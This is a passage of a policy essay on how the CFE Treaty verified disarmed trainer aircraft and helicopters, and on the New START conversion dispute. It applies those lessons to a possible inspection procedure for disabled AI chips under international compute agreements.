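The rules on missing equipment were weaker for trainers than for helicopters. If a base had fewer combat helicopters than the latest report listed, the escorts had to explain where the others were. If more than 15 per cent were missing, the team could go on to inspect the missing helicopters there. Both rules cover combat helicopters, including combat support helicopters, but neither mentions certified trainers. Inspectors could have noticed that the 12 trainers on the yearly list were gone, but the escorts had no specific duty to say where the trainers were. The team could have recorded the absence in its report,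 and another state could have visited later.

Seals or tags would have helped, but the certification rules provided for neither. Koulik and Kokoski suggest that the treaty made little use of tags because there were so many weapons to mark, and because inspectors were not stationed at factories, where tagging would have been easiest. Neither reason applies well to certified trainers. No state could have more than 550 of them, and the owner had already brought them to a site where inspectors could examine them.

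Sandia Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, was developing a tag made of clear acrylic with tiny reflective particles in it. A technician would paint it onto a weapon and record the random pattern of the particles, which would be hard to copy. An inspector could read the pattern again years later. Another design under development combined a bar code with a plastic cast of a small patch of the weapon's surface, which a laboratory could compare with a later cast under an electron microscope.

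These tags could have proved that a trainer was the same one inspectors had seen before, but not that it was still disarmed. To check that, inspectors would have needed seals that broke when someone reinstalled a part. Seals on access panels would not have lasted, because mechanics have to open the panels for maintenance. Seals on the disabled fittings under the wings would have been more practical, because nobody had a legitimate reason to touch those fittings.

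Without seals, other states had to look for signs of re-arming from outside. Satellite images could not show the inside of a cockpit or the underside of a wing, but they were more likely to show bombs on trolleys beside a trainer. Reconnaissance aircraft could photograph a base at an angle from across a border, and their photographs might have shown a rack under a wing. Koulik and Kokoski put the resolution of such photographs at 15 centimetres for the American U-2 and TR-1. The treaty had no system of inspection flights, which the parties had left for later talks.

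Training was harder to hide than equipment. Re-armed trainers were of limited use unless pilots practised with them, and a flying school that began sending aircraft to a bombing range would have attracted attention. Koulik and Kokoski describe how West German aircraft intercepted radio traffic that revealed how Warsaw Pact units were organised, and similar interceptions might have picked up bombing practice. The 1990 Vienna Document, a separate European agreement on military openness, provided for observers at certain exercises and for visits to air bases. Observers and visitors could have seen a MiG-21U carrying bombs, although they had no right to look inside it. Their governments could then have used a declared site inspection to examine the inside.

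A country that re-armed its trainers only in the last weeks before a war could have avoided most of these risks. Its pilots would have had little recent weapons practice, but inspectors might well not have come in time. The later checks were much better suited to catching an air force that kept armed trainers outside the count year after year.

The protocols don't specify what should happen if inspectors found a re-armed trainer. The inspectors could record the facts in their report, and their government could raise the matter with the Joint Consultative Group. The aircraft would presumably have counted as a combat aircraft again, since it was an armed version of a listed type. The owner might then have had trouble getting it back out of the count, because the period for certifying trainers closed after 40 months and the trainer protocol (text from the Federation of American Scientists) has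 no procedure for certifying one a second time. Helicopter conversions had no such deadline, so the owner of a re-armed helicopter could have removed the guided-weapon equipment again and sent out a new notice.

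## How certification was used and disputed

The main published totals don't separate the trainers and helicopters that owners disarmed from those they destroyed, so they give only an upper limit on the number disarmed. Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, puts the reductions by all 30 states at 47,424 pieces of equipment by the November 1995 deadline, including 2,096 combat aircraft and 249 attack helicopters. The treaty treats disarming and certification as a form of reduction, so the aircraft figure should include any certified trainers, and the helicopter figure any helicopters converted by the deadline. Aircraft and helicopters together made up about 5 per cent of the reductions, so certification accounted for at most a small part of them.

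### How many aircraft and helicopters

Neither Wallner nor the history of the American inspection agency published by the Federation of American Scientists names the states that certified trainers or helicopters, or gives the number of each certified. The history does give each group's total holdings before and after the reductions.

| | July 1992 | Ceiling | November 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern combat aircraft | 8,544 | 6,800 | 5,873 |
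| Western combat aircraft | 5,118 | 6,662 | 4,301 |
| Eastern attack helicopters | 1,545 | 2,000 | 1,466 |
| Western attack helicopters | 1,685 | 2,000 | 1,283 |

The eastern group started 1,744 aircraft over its ceiling and finished 927 under it. Unless its members certified more than 927 trainers, they could have left all those trainers armed and still met the group's limit. The group therefore probably didn't need certification to meet its limit, though an individual state may have needed it to meet its national one.

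This was hard to foresee in 1990, when disarming 550 trainers seemed likely to resolve much of the Soviet surplus. The protocol gave the allowance of 550 to each State Party, so after the Soviet Union broke up, its eight successor states in the treaty could, on a literal reading, have certified 4,400 trainers between them. They must have certified fewer than half that number, because all 30 states together reduced only 2,096 combat aircraft by all methods.

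Combat aircraft holdings fell by 3,488 in the two groups combined, 1,392 more than the reported reductions. Attack helicopter holdings fell by 481, nearly twice the reported 249. The additional aircraft and helicopters must have left the count in other ways, such as export, transfer out of the treaty area or accidents. A fall in a country's holdings is therefore poor evidence that it certified any aircraft or helicopters.

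Later national figures have the same problem. According to the UK Ministry of Defence (2017), British attack helicopters in the treaty area fell by 48 per cent between 2007 and 2017, while combat support helicopters rose by 1 per cent. If Britain had converted many attack helicopters, its combat support fleet should have grown by more, unless it was retiring others at the same time. Britain was replacing its Lynx attack helicopters with a newer type, the Wildcat, which explains part of the fall without any conversions. The yearly totals can't show how many helicopters were converted because they give only the net result of purchases, retirements, moves and changes of category.

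Governments have better figures. Every state had to declare at the start how many trainers it intended to certify, and every completed certification produced a notice with serial numbers. Anyone with a full set of those notices could quickly count the certified aircraft.

### How many inspections

Wallner counts 2,351 inspections of all kinds between the treaty's entry into force and the end of the reductions. NATO countries carried out 1,557 of them. Neither Wallner nor the American history reports how many were certification inspections.

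That number could probably be worked out from VERITY, a NATO database that held treaty notices and inspection reports, including the time, place and type of each inspection. NATO offered the eastern states access in November 1993, and the expanded system started in March 1994. According to Wallner, every eastern state except Moldova eventually used it.

The VERITY database also partly addressed a weakness in the certification procedure. A state that hadn't sent inspectors had 30 days to object, but it might have had little information on which to base an objection. With VERITY, it could look up the notices and read another country's inspection report. This helped only if the inspectors had written more than the treaty required.

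NATO countries also took guest inspectors from allied countries on 1,247 of their 1,557 inspections, and 165 guest inspectors from eastern states had taken part by November 1995. A joint team lets several governments see the same cockpit without each paying for its own visit. Wallner reports that inspections by a single country cost more, were harder to do and were less efficient.

The eastern states carried out far fewer inspections. On average, they accepted more than twice as many as they carried out, and Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova carried out none. Every state had the same right to attend every certification, but this right gave little protection to governments that couldn't afford to use it. In practice, NATO members could check a batch of MiG-21Us much more easily than Moldova could check a batch of French helicopters.

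### Why an owner might have chosen something else

Cost should have made certification attractive. Taking the weapon equipment out of a trainer was presumably cheaper than cutting up the aircraft, and the owner could still fly it. Germany had the second-largest obligation to reduce equipment, after Russia, because it had taken over East Germany's weapons, and Wallner puts its total costs at more than 100 million Deutschmarks. Belarus stopped its reductions in February 1995, saying that it couldn't afford them and would rather sell its surplus tanks than pay to destroy them. It resumed in October, after Germany had offered reassurance and Belarus had received its first technical help.

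But exporting surplus weapons was better still, because an exported aircraft brought in money or goodwill and needed no disarming. Germany met a substantial part of its obligation by selling or giving equipment to NATO allies, and several Central and Eastern European countries also exported theirs. Certification therefore mainly suited air forces that wanted to keep their old trainers.

Wallner reports that a number of countries also lowered the amount of equipment they had to reduce by using the treaty's exemption for equipment awaiting export. Russia went further and declared several hundred weapons to be awaiting removal from the treaty area, a category that did not exist in the treaty. Certification was a more demanding way to remove a weapon from the count, because the owner had to physically change the aircraft and show the result.

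### What states actually argued about

Wallner mentions no objection to a certification, no failed certification inspection and no suspected re-arming. He found that the 2,351 inspections had turned up no serious difficulties or signs of violations, apart from isolated cases and inspectors' inability to visit the war zones of the Caucasus.

The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) covers later years and is much more critical. The United States judged that 25 states were complying in 2010 and five were not: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. The department lists 11 issues with Russia, some dating from the 1990s, five with Armenia, three with Azerbaijan and one with Belarus. None of the 20 concerns a certified trainer or helicopter.

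Several do concern other equipment that looked like counted weapons. The department accused Russia of wrongly labelling armoured vehicles as "ambulances", which the treaty exempts. It also said Russia had reported some infantry fighting vehicles as exempt look-alikes and later stopped reporting them at all. Armenia had apparently failed to declare some of its look-alike personnel carriers.

A state could call a vehicle an ambulance without giving 15 days' notice, supplying photographs of the conversion or waiting for objections. Certification was harder to abuse because other states could examine the claim before the aircraft stopped being counted. That may be why states argued about labels and not about certified aircraft. But perhaps states certified few aircraft, or didn't think an old MiG-21U was important enough to dispute. The Joint Consultative Group's confidentiality could also have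 hidden disputes that governments settled quickly.

Other disputes were about access, which would have affected later checks on certified equipment. The United States complained that Russia had denied inspectors full access before 2001 and had supplied improper site diagrams. It also disagreed with Belarus about where a declared site ended. Belarus said the host state set the boundary, while the United States thought the site extended to its outermost natural or man-made boundaries. If Belarus was right, a host state could have drawn the boundary to exclude a hangar holding certified trainers.

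Belarus accepted inspections above its quota if the visiting country paid the entire cost. In 2010, NATO countries made five such visits in addition to five within the quota. If inspectors chose a different base each time, the extra visits would have doubled the chance that they saw a given base that year. Russia accepted fewer extra visits. In 2006 it refused to let an American inspection go ahead as an extra visit instead of a quota one, and in 2007 it refused a British extra inspection on grounds the United States considered improper.

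Wallner also reports that states failed to send some notices, missed deadlines for the yearly exchange and gave inconsistent data. He says this was mostly because officials were overworked or couldn't get information from conflict areas, and he doesn't link any of it to certifications.

### The 1999 adaptation

By the late 1990s the treaty's two groups no longer made sense. The Warsaw Treaty Organization was gone, and the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland had joined NATO. On 19 November 1999 the parties signed an agreement to replace the group ceilings with national and territorial ones. The text, the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), runs to more than 100 pages and rewrites much of the original. (The OSCE is the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.)

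The negotiators changed very little about certification. They kept the 15 days' notice, the two days on site, the right to enter the cockpit and have panels opened, the 30-day objection period, and the lists of parts that owners had to remove. Helicopter owners could still refuse to switch on a weapon component, and a single state could still delay a certification indefinitely.

The changes they did make were these:

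| Subject | Original treaty | Adapted treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a certification site | Only states in the same group | Any States Parties |
| Uncounted Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters | Up to 100 for the Soviet Union | Up to 100 for eight successor states, each with its own limit |
| Inspection reports | The inspecting state could pass them on | The inspecting state had to give them to any party that asked |

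The Mi-24 limits were 50 for Russia, 18 for Ukraine, 16 for Belarus, four each for Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova, and none for Kazakhstan. Any helicopters above a state's limit would have counted as attack helicopters, whatever their equipment. This was an improvement because other states could have checked each country against a single number, but it didn't solve the problem of telling which helicopters were exempt.

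The right to see any inspection report would have helped small countries the most. A government with no inspectors at a certification could have asked for the report during the 30 days, without relying on an ally to share it or on a database with no legal status.

In the adapted treaty, the negotiators updated the procedure for disarming trainers but kept the rule that states could certify them only within 40 months of the original treaty's entry into force. That period had ended in 1995, so no state could have started using the updated trainer procedure, and only the helicopter procedure was still open.

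The negotiators took a different approach to weapons that a state chose to dispose of beyond its obligations. One way for the state to prove that it had destroyed them was to display each weapon, fully assembled, in a marked area for at least 14 days before destroying it, then its parts in the same place for 14 days afterwards. The 1999 text shows that the parties could devise a before-and-after check that took fairly little effort, but they didn't extend it to disarmed aircraft.

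The adapted treaty never entered into force. NATO members withheld ratification because Russian forces remained in Georgia and Moldova without those countries' consent. The original rules, including the division into two groups that no longer existed, stayed in force until the treaty stopped working.

### What happened when inspections stopped

On 14 July 2007 Russia notified the Netherlands, which keeps the treaty's official records, that it would suspend its obligations in 150 days. From 12 December 2007 Russia sent no yearly data and refused all inspections, according to the US Department of State. The other parties kept applying the treaty, and the United States argued that neither the treaty nor general international law justified the suspension.

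Russia gave notice of full withdrawal on 9 June 2023, and the withdrawal took effect on 7 November. NATO members responded by suspending the treaty. The Dutch record of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* lists starting dates of 7 November 2023 for Bulgaria, 7 December for France, 7 February 2024 for Belgium and Canada, and 8 April for Germany. Germany explained that without Russia its duties had become "to a large extent unilateral obligations". Georgia and Belarus also suspended the treaty. Belarus suspended it towards Poland and the Czech Republic in October 2023 and towards all other parties in June 2024.

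France and Germany both stressed that they had suspended the treaty rather than withdrawn from it, so that they could return to it later. The treaty therefore still legally exists among 29 states, but most of them no longer apply it. The Dutch record shows no later decision by France, Germany, Belgium, Bulgaria or Canada to resume it.

In December 2007, Russia began refusing declared site and challenge inspections. Equipment that had already been certified was checked only during those inspections, so the checks in Russia ended. Russia's yearly lists of where the equipment was also stopped. Since then, Russia could have refitted a certified trainer or Mi-8 without any risk that a treaty inspector would examine it.

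Russia still sent other states some data under the Vienna Document and a separate worldwide exchange of military information, and American officials used both to follow Russian forces. The data helped them track numbers and locations, but it gave nobody the right to look inside a particular aircraft.

A disarmed aircraft stayed disarmed only if its owner left it that way, and without inspections other states had to guess whether it had been re-armed. By contrast, a tank that a Russian crew cut up in 1994 was still scrap in 2008, whether or not inspectors could visit. The lack of inspections probably mattered little for the trainers, since most were old types of limited military value by 2007. It mattered more for helicopters, because the Mi-8 family was still in wide use and was easier to re-arm.

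### A similar dispute over nuclear weapons

The American and Russian governments had a serious public dispute about conversions under a different treaty, New START, which was signed in 2010 and limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Each side had until 5 February 2018 to reduce its launchers and nuclear bombers, deployed and non-deployed, to a total of 800.

The United States met the limit partly by converting submarines and bombers that it kept in service. On each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines, the Navy disabled four of the 24 tubes that launch Trident II missiles, which removed 56 launchers from the count. The Air Force altered 41 B-52H bombers so that they could carry only conventional weapons.

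On the day of the deadline, the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that Russia had met its own limits. It complained that Russia could not confirm that the converted American launchers and bombers were unusable for nuclear weapons, as the treaty required. The State Department answered that the conversions complied with the treaty, because the tubes could no longer launch ballistic missiles and the bombers could no longer use nuclear weapons.

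The United States had declared 800 launchers and bombers, the most allowed, so adding back the 97 disputed ones would have put it about 12 per cent over the limit, at 897. Russia later put the disputed total at 101, which included four missile silos that the United States had classed as training launchers.

The dispute arose partly because New START let the owner choose how to convert a weapon but also required that the other side be able to confirm the result. The Americans argued mainly that the converted equipment didn't work. The Russians argued that they couldn't confirm this, and they worried that the United States could reverse the changes. Both could have been right, because a launch tube can be unusable on the day of an inspection and still be repairable, especially on a submarine whose crew maintains 20 working tubes of the same design.

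Under the CFE rule, a Russian objection within 30 days would have kept the 97 launchers and bombers in the count until the two governments resolved the dispute, leaving the United States over its limit or forcing it to cut something else. Under New START, the United States left them out of its figures while the argument continued, and Russia could do little except complain. The CFE rule gives an objector too much power, but the American conversions show that without it, the owner benefits from a conversion the other side has never accepted.

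The United States and Russia extended New START for five years in 2021 without resolving the dispute. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, chiefly over the war in Ukraine, but it also repeated its complaint about the conversions. When the treaty expired in February 2026, the two sides still had not agreed on whether the 97 launchers and bombers should have counted.

More inspections alone would probably not have settled the dispute. Russian inspectors could look at converted equipment under New START, but this didn't help much when the governments disagreed about what the inspectors needed to see. The governments would have had a better chance of settling it if they had agreed on how to convert the equipment, and on what evidence would prove the conversion, before the Navy disabled the first tube.

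## Disabling an AI chip so that it no longer counts

The CFE Treaty defined an attack helicopter by its guided-weapon equipment, so owners knew what to remove for a helicopter to stop counting as one. No treaty counts AI chips yet, but researchers have drafted several proposals, and the definitions in them give a fair idea of what an owner would have to change on a chip.

### What the proposals would count

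Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Under their draft, the United States, China and other countries would ban the largest AI training runs and keep most AI chips in facilities that inspectors can monitor. A covered chip is one that an agreement counts, limits or confines to monitored facilities.

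The draft measures chips against Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A newer chip with twice that speed counts as two "H100-equivalents". Any group of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s has to go into a monitored facility. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits a second connect the machines that hold them, or if they work together on a task. One H100 under a researcher's desk is therefore exempt, while 24 in one building are covered.

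The limit of 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the limit by accident. These chips would need about a week to perform 10²² training operations, the threshold for monitoring, and two years to reach 10²⁴, above which the draft bans training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the limit of 16.

Other proposals set a different threshold or none at all. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight of them and find that only four set numerical thresholds. One of these, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for computing facilities above 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 100 H100s. Another, by Anthony Aguirre, sets the threshold ten times higher.

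*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) defines an AI chip by its function, as one that "efficiently executes computational operations for AI development or deployment". The definition sets no numerical threshold, so an owner couldn't tell how much slower a chip would have to become before it stopped being an AI chip.

### Whether an altered chip can leave

None of these definitions includes a procedure for exempting a chip that its owner has weakened. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, broken and surplus chips still count as working chips until the agreement's technical body certifies their destruction. The owner can also make a chip permanently inoperable, but only under supervision and by an approved method, and can't salvage or resell the parts without permission. These rules are much stricter than the CFE procedure, in which inspectors had no right to watch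 the disarming and owners could keep what they removed. However, the draft has no procedure for exempting a chip that still partly works.

An owner might argue that a disabled chip already counts for less under the draft's definition. The draft adds up the "effective computing capacity" of a group of chips without explaining "effective", so a chip running at a tenth of its speed could perhaps count as a tenth of a chip. The commentary suggests otherwise, because it requires monitoring for any chips above the limit that "could be configured for training or running AIs". On that reading, a chip with a software lock would still count, since the owner could remove the lock. The draft also forbids governments to split up, conceal or reassign chips so that a group falls outside the definition. Disabling isn't on that list, but a government that disabled chips to escape monitoring could expect objections.

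Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in the eight proposals into 34 categories, none of which covers altering a chip so that it no longer counts. Some measures limit chips by slowing their links or capping their speed, but inspectors continue to monitor those chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) discusses unplugging chips or whole data centres and checking by camera or power use that they stay off. An unplugged chip keeps all its abilities, so this works only while someone keeps checking.

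The CFE Treaty hardly appears in this work. In their articles and commentary, Scher and colleagues cite nuclear treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention and even the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, but not the CFE Treaty. Baker and colleagues mention it once, among related work, and describe its verification as similar to that of nuclear arms control. An earlier paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), draws its lessons from nuclear agreements. This is unfortunate, because chips are more like the equipment CFE inspectors dealt with than like missile silos. That equipment was ordinary, existed in large numbers and could look the same whether or not it counted.

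### Three grounds for an exemption

An owner could give any of three reasons why a chip shouldn't count.

| The owner's claim | Example | Closest CFE procedure |
|---|---|---|
| It never met the definition | A slow model that the factory made from the same design as a covered chip | Certification alone |
| The owner has altered it so that it no longer meets the definition | An H100 with most of its arithmetic units disabled | Disarming and certification |
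| It still meets the definition but does only permitted work | An H100 that runs an existing chatbot | None |

Certification alone would be useful for chips because manufacturers often sell several products from one design, and a slow model and a fast one can look as alike as two Mi-8 helicopters. The CFE rule for trainers that had never been armed would work well here. The owner would have to describe the fast model too, so that inspectors knew what the slow one should lack.

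The CFE procedure offers no model for exempting a capable chip that is doing permitted work, because the treaty counted aircraft by what they could do. An armed trainer counted even if it was used only to train pilots. The case for ignoring use is stronger for chips. An air force that wants to send trainers to war has to arm them and retrain their pilots, whereas a data-centre operator can stop a chatbot and start a training run on the same chips the same day, which would make a certificate for those chips worthless. Scher and colleagues allow permitted work but keep the chips under continuous monitoring, which seems the only sensible way to allow it.

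The nearest CFE parallel is the exception for 100 Soviet Mi-24s equipped for jobs such as reconnaissance. In its commentary on the treaty, the US government calls this "in effect, a special counting rule". The exception was tolerable because it covered so few helicopters.

Some proposals for export controls would exempt a capable chip because its maker has added security features. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington think tank, suggested that new export restrictions should not apply to chips with certain features of this kind. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would tighten controls only on less secure chips. Its examples of security features include slower links and a licence without which the chip stops working normally. The US export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has asked for technical solutions that could exempt chips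 it would otherwise control, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Request for Comments* answers that request. An inspector would have to check that such a chip still had its extra equipment, as with the exempt Mi-24s, and that the equipment still worked.

### What an owner could disable

A state can disarm an aircraft by removing parts such as its bomb racks, but an AI chip has no equivalent part to remove. In an H100, the processor and its memory sit side by side in one package. To disable the chip, the owner would have to weaken its arithmetic, its memory or its links to other chips.

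AI work consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and the H100 has special matrix units for this. If the owner disabled all of them, the ordinary arithmetic units could still perform about 67 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. The chip would keep about 14 per cent of its performance by the formula Scher and colleagues use to compare chips, which multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits. It could still run weather or engineering simulations. Disabling the matrix units is the closest match to disarming a trainer aircraft, which could then do everything except fight. But the hundreds of matrix units are spread across the silicon and can't be removed, so the owner can only stop them working, as with a hardpoint built into a wing.

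A chip with less memory can't hold a large AI model, so the owner has to divide the model among more chips, but the chip still runs small models just as fast. Under the MIRI draft, an owner would gain little by reducing only the memory or only the arithmetic speed, because the draft covers any set of chips that exceeds either limit. Seventeen H100s slowed to a tenth of their speed would still be covered, since together they hold 1,360 gigabytes of memory and the limit is 1,280.

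Cutting the links between chips leaves each one fully capable, but it restricts training because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly to train a large model. Running a finished model takes much less communication. According to Scher and colleagues, slow cables could therefore limit chips to running existing models, at least with the algorithms of 2025. Their draft would still count such chips if they were in one building.

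The method matters as much as the target.

| Method | What the owner does | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Changes the built-in software that sets the chip's limits | Easy for anyone who can load other firmware |
| Blown fuses | Permanently alters tiny elements that tell the chip which of its parts to use | Hard, although the disabled parts may still be intact |
| Cut connections | Breaks a path on the circuit board or inside the package | Workshops can repair many boards; repairs inside the package are much harder |
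| Removed parts | Takes away memory or networking hardware | Easy with a standard spare part, very hard if the part was inside the package |

Many chips accept only firmware digitally signed by the manufacturer. This stops most owners from changing the firmware, but a government could pressure the manufacturer or steal the signing key. Scher and colleagues doubt that the security of current AI chips would withstand a determined state.

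Fuses are a better method, and manufacturers already use them to switch off parts of chips permanently, partly so that they can sell chips with small flaws. The full H100 design has 144 processor blocks, and Nvidia sells its main version with 132 working. An agreement could require the same treatment on a larger scale, but an owner could probably disable blocks on a finished chip only if the manufacturer had built in a way to do so. A fuse may also only store a setting that keeps the blocks off, and they could work again if someone found a way to bypass it.

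Removing the memory from inside the chip's package would probably disable the chip for longest. To replace it, the owner would need high-bandwidth memory, which Koopmanschap and Barten say only three firms make, and advanced packaging, where the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates. An air force, by contrast, could replace a bomb rack with a spare from its stores. However, removing the memory without ruining the processor would also be very difficult. Gaming graphics cards are easier to modify because their memory chips sit separately on the board, and repair workshops have replaced these chips to give cards more memory than the factory did.

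The easiest changes for an owner to make are mostly also the easiest to undo. For example, a network card can be unplugged or plugged back in within a minute. An owner that wanted to satisfy suspicious governments would therefore have to accept some risk of destroying the chips.

### What happened to restricted products

Chips weakened to comply with American export controls can still be powerful. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded both a performance limit and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second and its AI arithmetic unchanged. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Scher and colleagues estimate that the training run took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the total that their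 draft would ban. Even with less than half the H100's link speed, a skilled developer could evidently train a model close to the best of its time.

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the definition to drop link speed and rely on arithmetic performance, in total and per unit of chip area. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scored 2,368 on the formula for total performance, just under one of the new limits, 2,400. It had about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic performance but more and faster memory. This made it poor for training but good for running finished models, where memory speed often matters more. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20 too, but by July it was promising to grant licences.

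The H20 is a good reason to test more than one property of a chip. If only arithmetic speed counted, an owner could keep 106 H20s in a building without exceeding the 16-H100 limit in the MIRI draft, but the memory limit reduces that number to 13.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also created a procedure similar to the CFE objection period. An exporter of certain chips can notify the agency, which reviews the sale with other departments, and the export can go ahead if none has objected after 25 days. However, this procedure covers sales, not alterations to chips.

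Export chips are weaker evidence on reversibility, because Nvidia set their limits before selling them. Graphics cards for gamers are more informative. In February 2021 Nvidia announced that its RTX 3060 would mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed, hoping that miners would leave the cards for gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that lifted the limit in many cases. The hardware was still capable of full speed, and independent programmers restored much of the lost speed on later cards, then all of it by May 2022.

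Limits set at the factory have failed too. In about 2009, buyers of some AMD processors found that they could turn on cores that AMD had switched off. A government that wanted to use its disabled AI chips again would have much stronger motives and far better engineers than those buyers or the miners, so an agreement between rivals should rely very little on a limit that exists only in software.

### Many weakened chips together

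Unlike disarmed trainer aircraft, which can't drop bombs however many there are, slowed AI chips can be combined to make up for their lost speed. Ten H100s at a tenth of their normal speed can do roughly the work of one at full speed. They would be less efficient because they would spend more time exchanging data, and the owner would need more space, equipment and electricity. This would cost a government more but wouldn't prevent it from using the chips this way.

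Partly disabled chips could add up to a large amount of uncounted computing power. *The Decoder's Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds (2026)* reports a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If owners reduced 1 per cent of these chips, equivalent to 150,000 H100s, to a tenth of their capacity, and an agreement then stopped counting them, they would still equal 15,000 H100s. By the MIRI draft's estimates, that many could complete a banned training run in less than a day. If poor coordination between the chips wasted nine-tenths of their capacity, the run would take about eight days.

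American officials have faced a similar problem. They added the limit on performance per unit of chip area partly to stop buyers from assembling a powerful system from many small chips. That limit would not cover disabled chips, because disabling a chip lowers its performance without reducing its area.

It would be better to keep counting weakened chips, but at a lower value. The CFE Treaty counted an aircraft fully or not at all, which made sense when disarming removed all of its fighting ability. An agreement could instead count a chip at a tenth of its former value if the owner had reliably disabled nine-tenths of it. This would fit the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which already adds up the capacity of the chips in a group. It would also be sensible to cap the number of weakened chips, as the CFE Treaty capped trainers at 550 per state, in case some owners found a way to restore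 them.

### Why a fixed limit ages

AI hardware is growing so fast that any number in an agreement will soon be outdated. According to the research group Epoch AI, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The capacity of the largest data centre has grown even faster, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI estimates that it was 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025.

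Individual chips improve too, so fewer of them are needed to exceed a limit expressed in H100s. Five of Nvidia's B300 chips have 1,440 gigabytes of memory, which is already over the 16-H100 limit. The B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue by early 2026, and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder. As ordinary office and laboratory machines exceeded the limit, more owners would want a way to take them out of the count.

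Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same result with less computation. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that thresholds must fall over time to keep covering dangerous systems. They also expect training methods that need less communication to make it easier to spread the work over scattered machines. This is a serious problem if a chip has been disabled by cutting its links, because the owner could regain some of the lost capability without touching the hardware.

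If developers halved the computation they need for a given task every year, a chip that its owner had cut to a tenth of its capacity could after three years do 80 per cent as much as the undamaged chip could at the start. A disarmed MiG-21U did not get better at bombing over time, so the CFE parties could certify it once and afterwards check only that nobody had put the weapons back.

Scher and colleagues try to slow this down by restricting research on better algorithms and more efficient chips. They also make the limits easy to change. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could immediately lower a limit for 30 days. Keeping it lower after that would need the approval of the United States and China, the first members of the governing council. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit of 16 H100s might have to drop to eight.

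Governments that agreed to exempt disabled chips would have to decide whether chips already exempted would count again if the limit for exemption were later lowered. Certificates could record each chip's remaining speed, memory and link capacity, so that governments could compare those figures with the new limit. But an owner that had permanently damaged expensive chips to get them exempted would be furious to see them counted again, and other owners would hesitate to disable theirs. Governments could guarantee each exemption for a few years, provided they were willing to accept whatever those chips became able to do in that time.

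## An inspection procedure for disabled AI chips

Governments willing to exempt disabled chips would first need a way to check them. The published proposals don't contain a complete procedure, but the CFE rules supply most of the steps, and the proposals for tracking counted chips supply some of the details.

Suppose a cloud company wants to disable the matrix units in 10,000 of its H100s and sell the chips to universities for weather and engineering simulations. These units perform most of the computation in AI. The table shows how the company's government could certify the batch. Steps marked "Inferred" extend a CFE rule to chips without support from a published proposal.

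| Step | What would happen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technical package | The government describes the circuits the company will disable and the method, and supplies sample chips | Inferred |
| Advance notice | The government announces the site, the dates, every serial number and the future owners | Partly published: Scher and colleagues want a register of chips and 14 days' notice of any transfer |
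| First visit | Inspectors record the identity of the working chips | Inferred, although Scher and colleagues want inspectors to oversee the destruction of chips |
| Inspection | Inspectors test a random sample of the disabled chips | Partly published: *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes random samples for checking chip designs |
| Completion notice | The government lists the chips that it has certified | Inferred |
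| Objection period | Other governments have 30 days to object, and the chips stay where they are | Inferred |
| Later checks | Owners keep a register up to date, and inspectors test some chips again | Register published in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*; repeat tests inferred |

The technical package would need more than the diagrams and photographs that air forces sent. A disabled H100 looks the same as a working one in a photograph, so other governments would need samples of both to measure. The United States could get working H100s from Nvidia. For a Chinese chip that nobody else had bought, the United States would depend on the samples that China chose to send.

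Chip inspectors should also visit before the chips are disabled, to confirm that the company has 10,000 working H100s. Otherwise the company could present broken chips under the serial numbers of working ones and keep the working ones elsewhere. CFE inspectors could not make such a visit before aircraft were disarmed.

Objections should be easier to settle than they were under the CFE Treaty. Governments could agree on a pass mark in advance, and any government that doubted the result could ask for a new random sample. However, the chips should stay in a monitored facility until the 30 days are over. An air force could keep flying a disputed trainer without much harm, but 10,000 chips would be hard to recall from hundreds of universities.

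### What replaces the open panel

When an escort removed a panel from a MiG-21U, the inspector could see an empty bracket where equipment had been. Inspectors cannot tell from the outside of a chip whether a matrix unit has been disabled, because the unit is still in the silicon either way.

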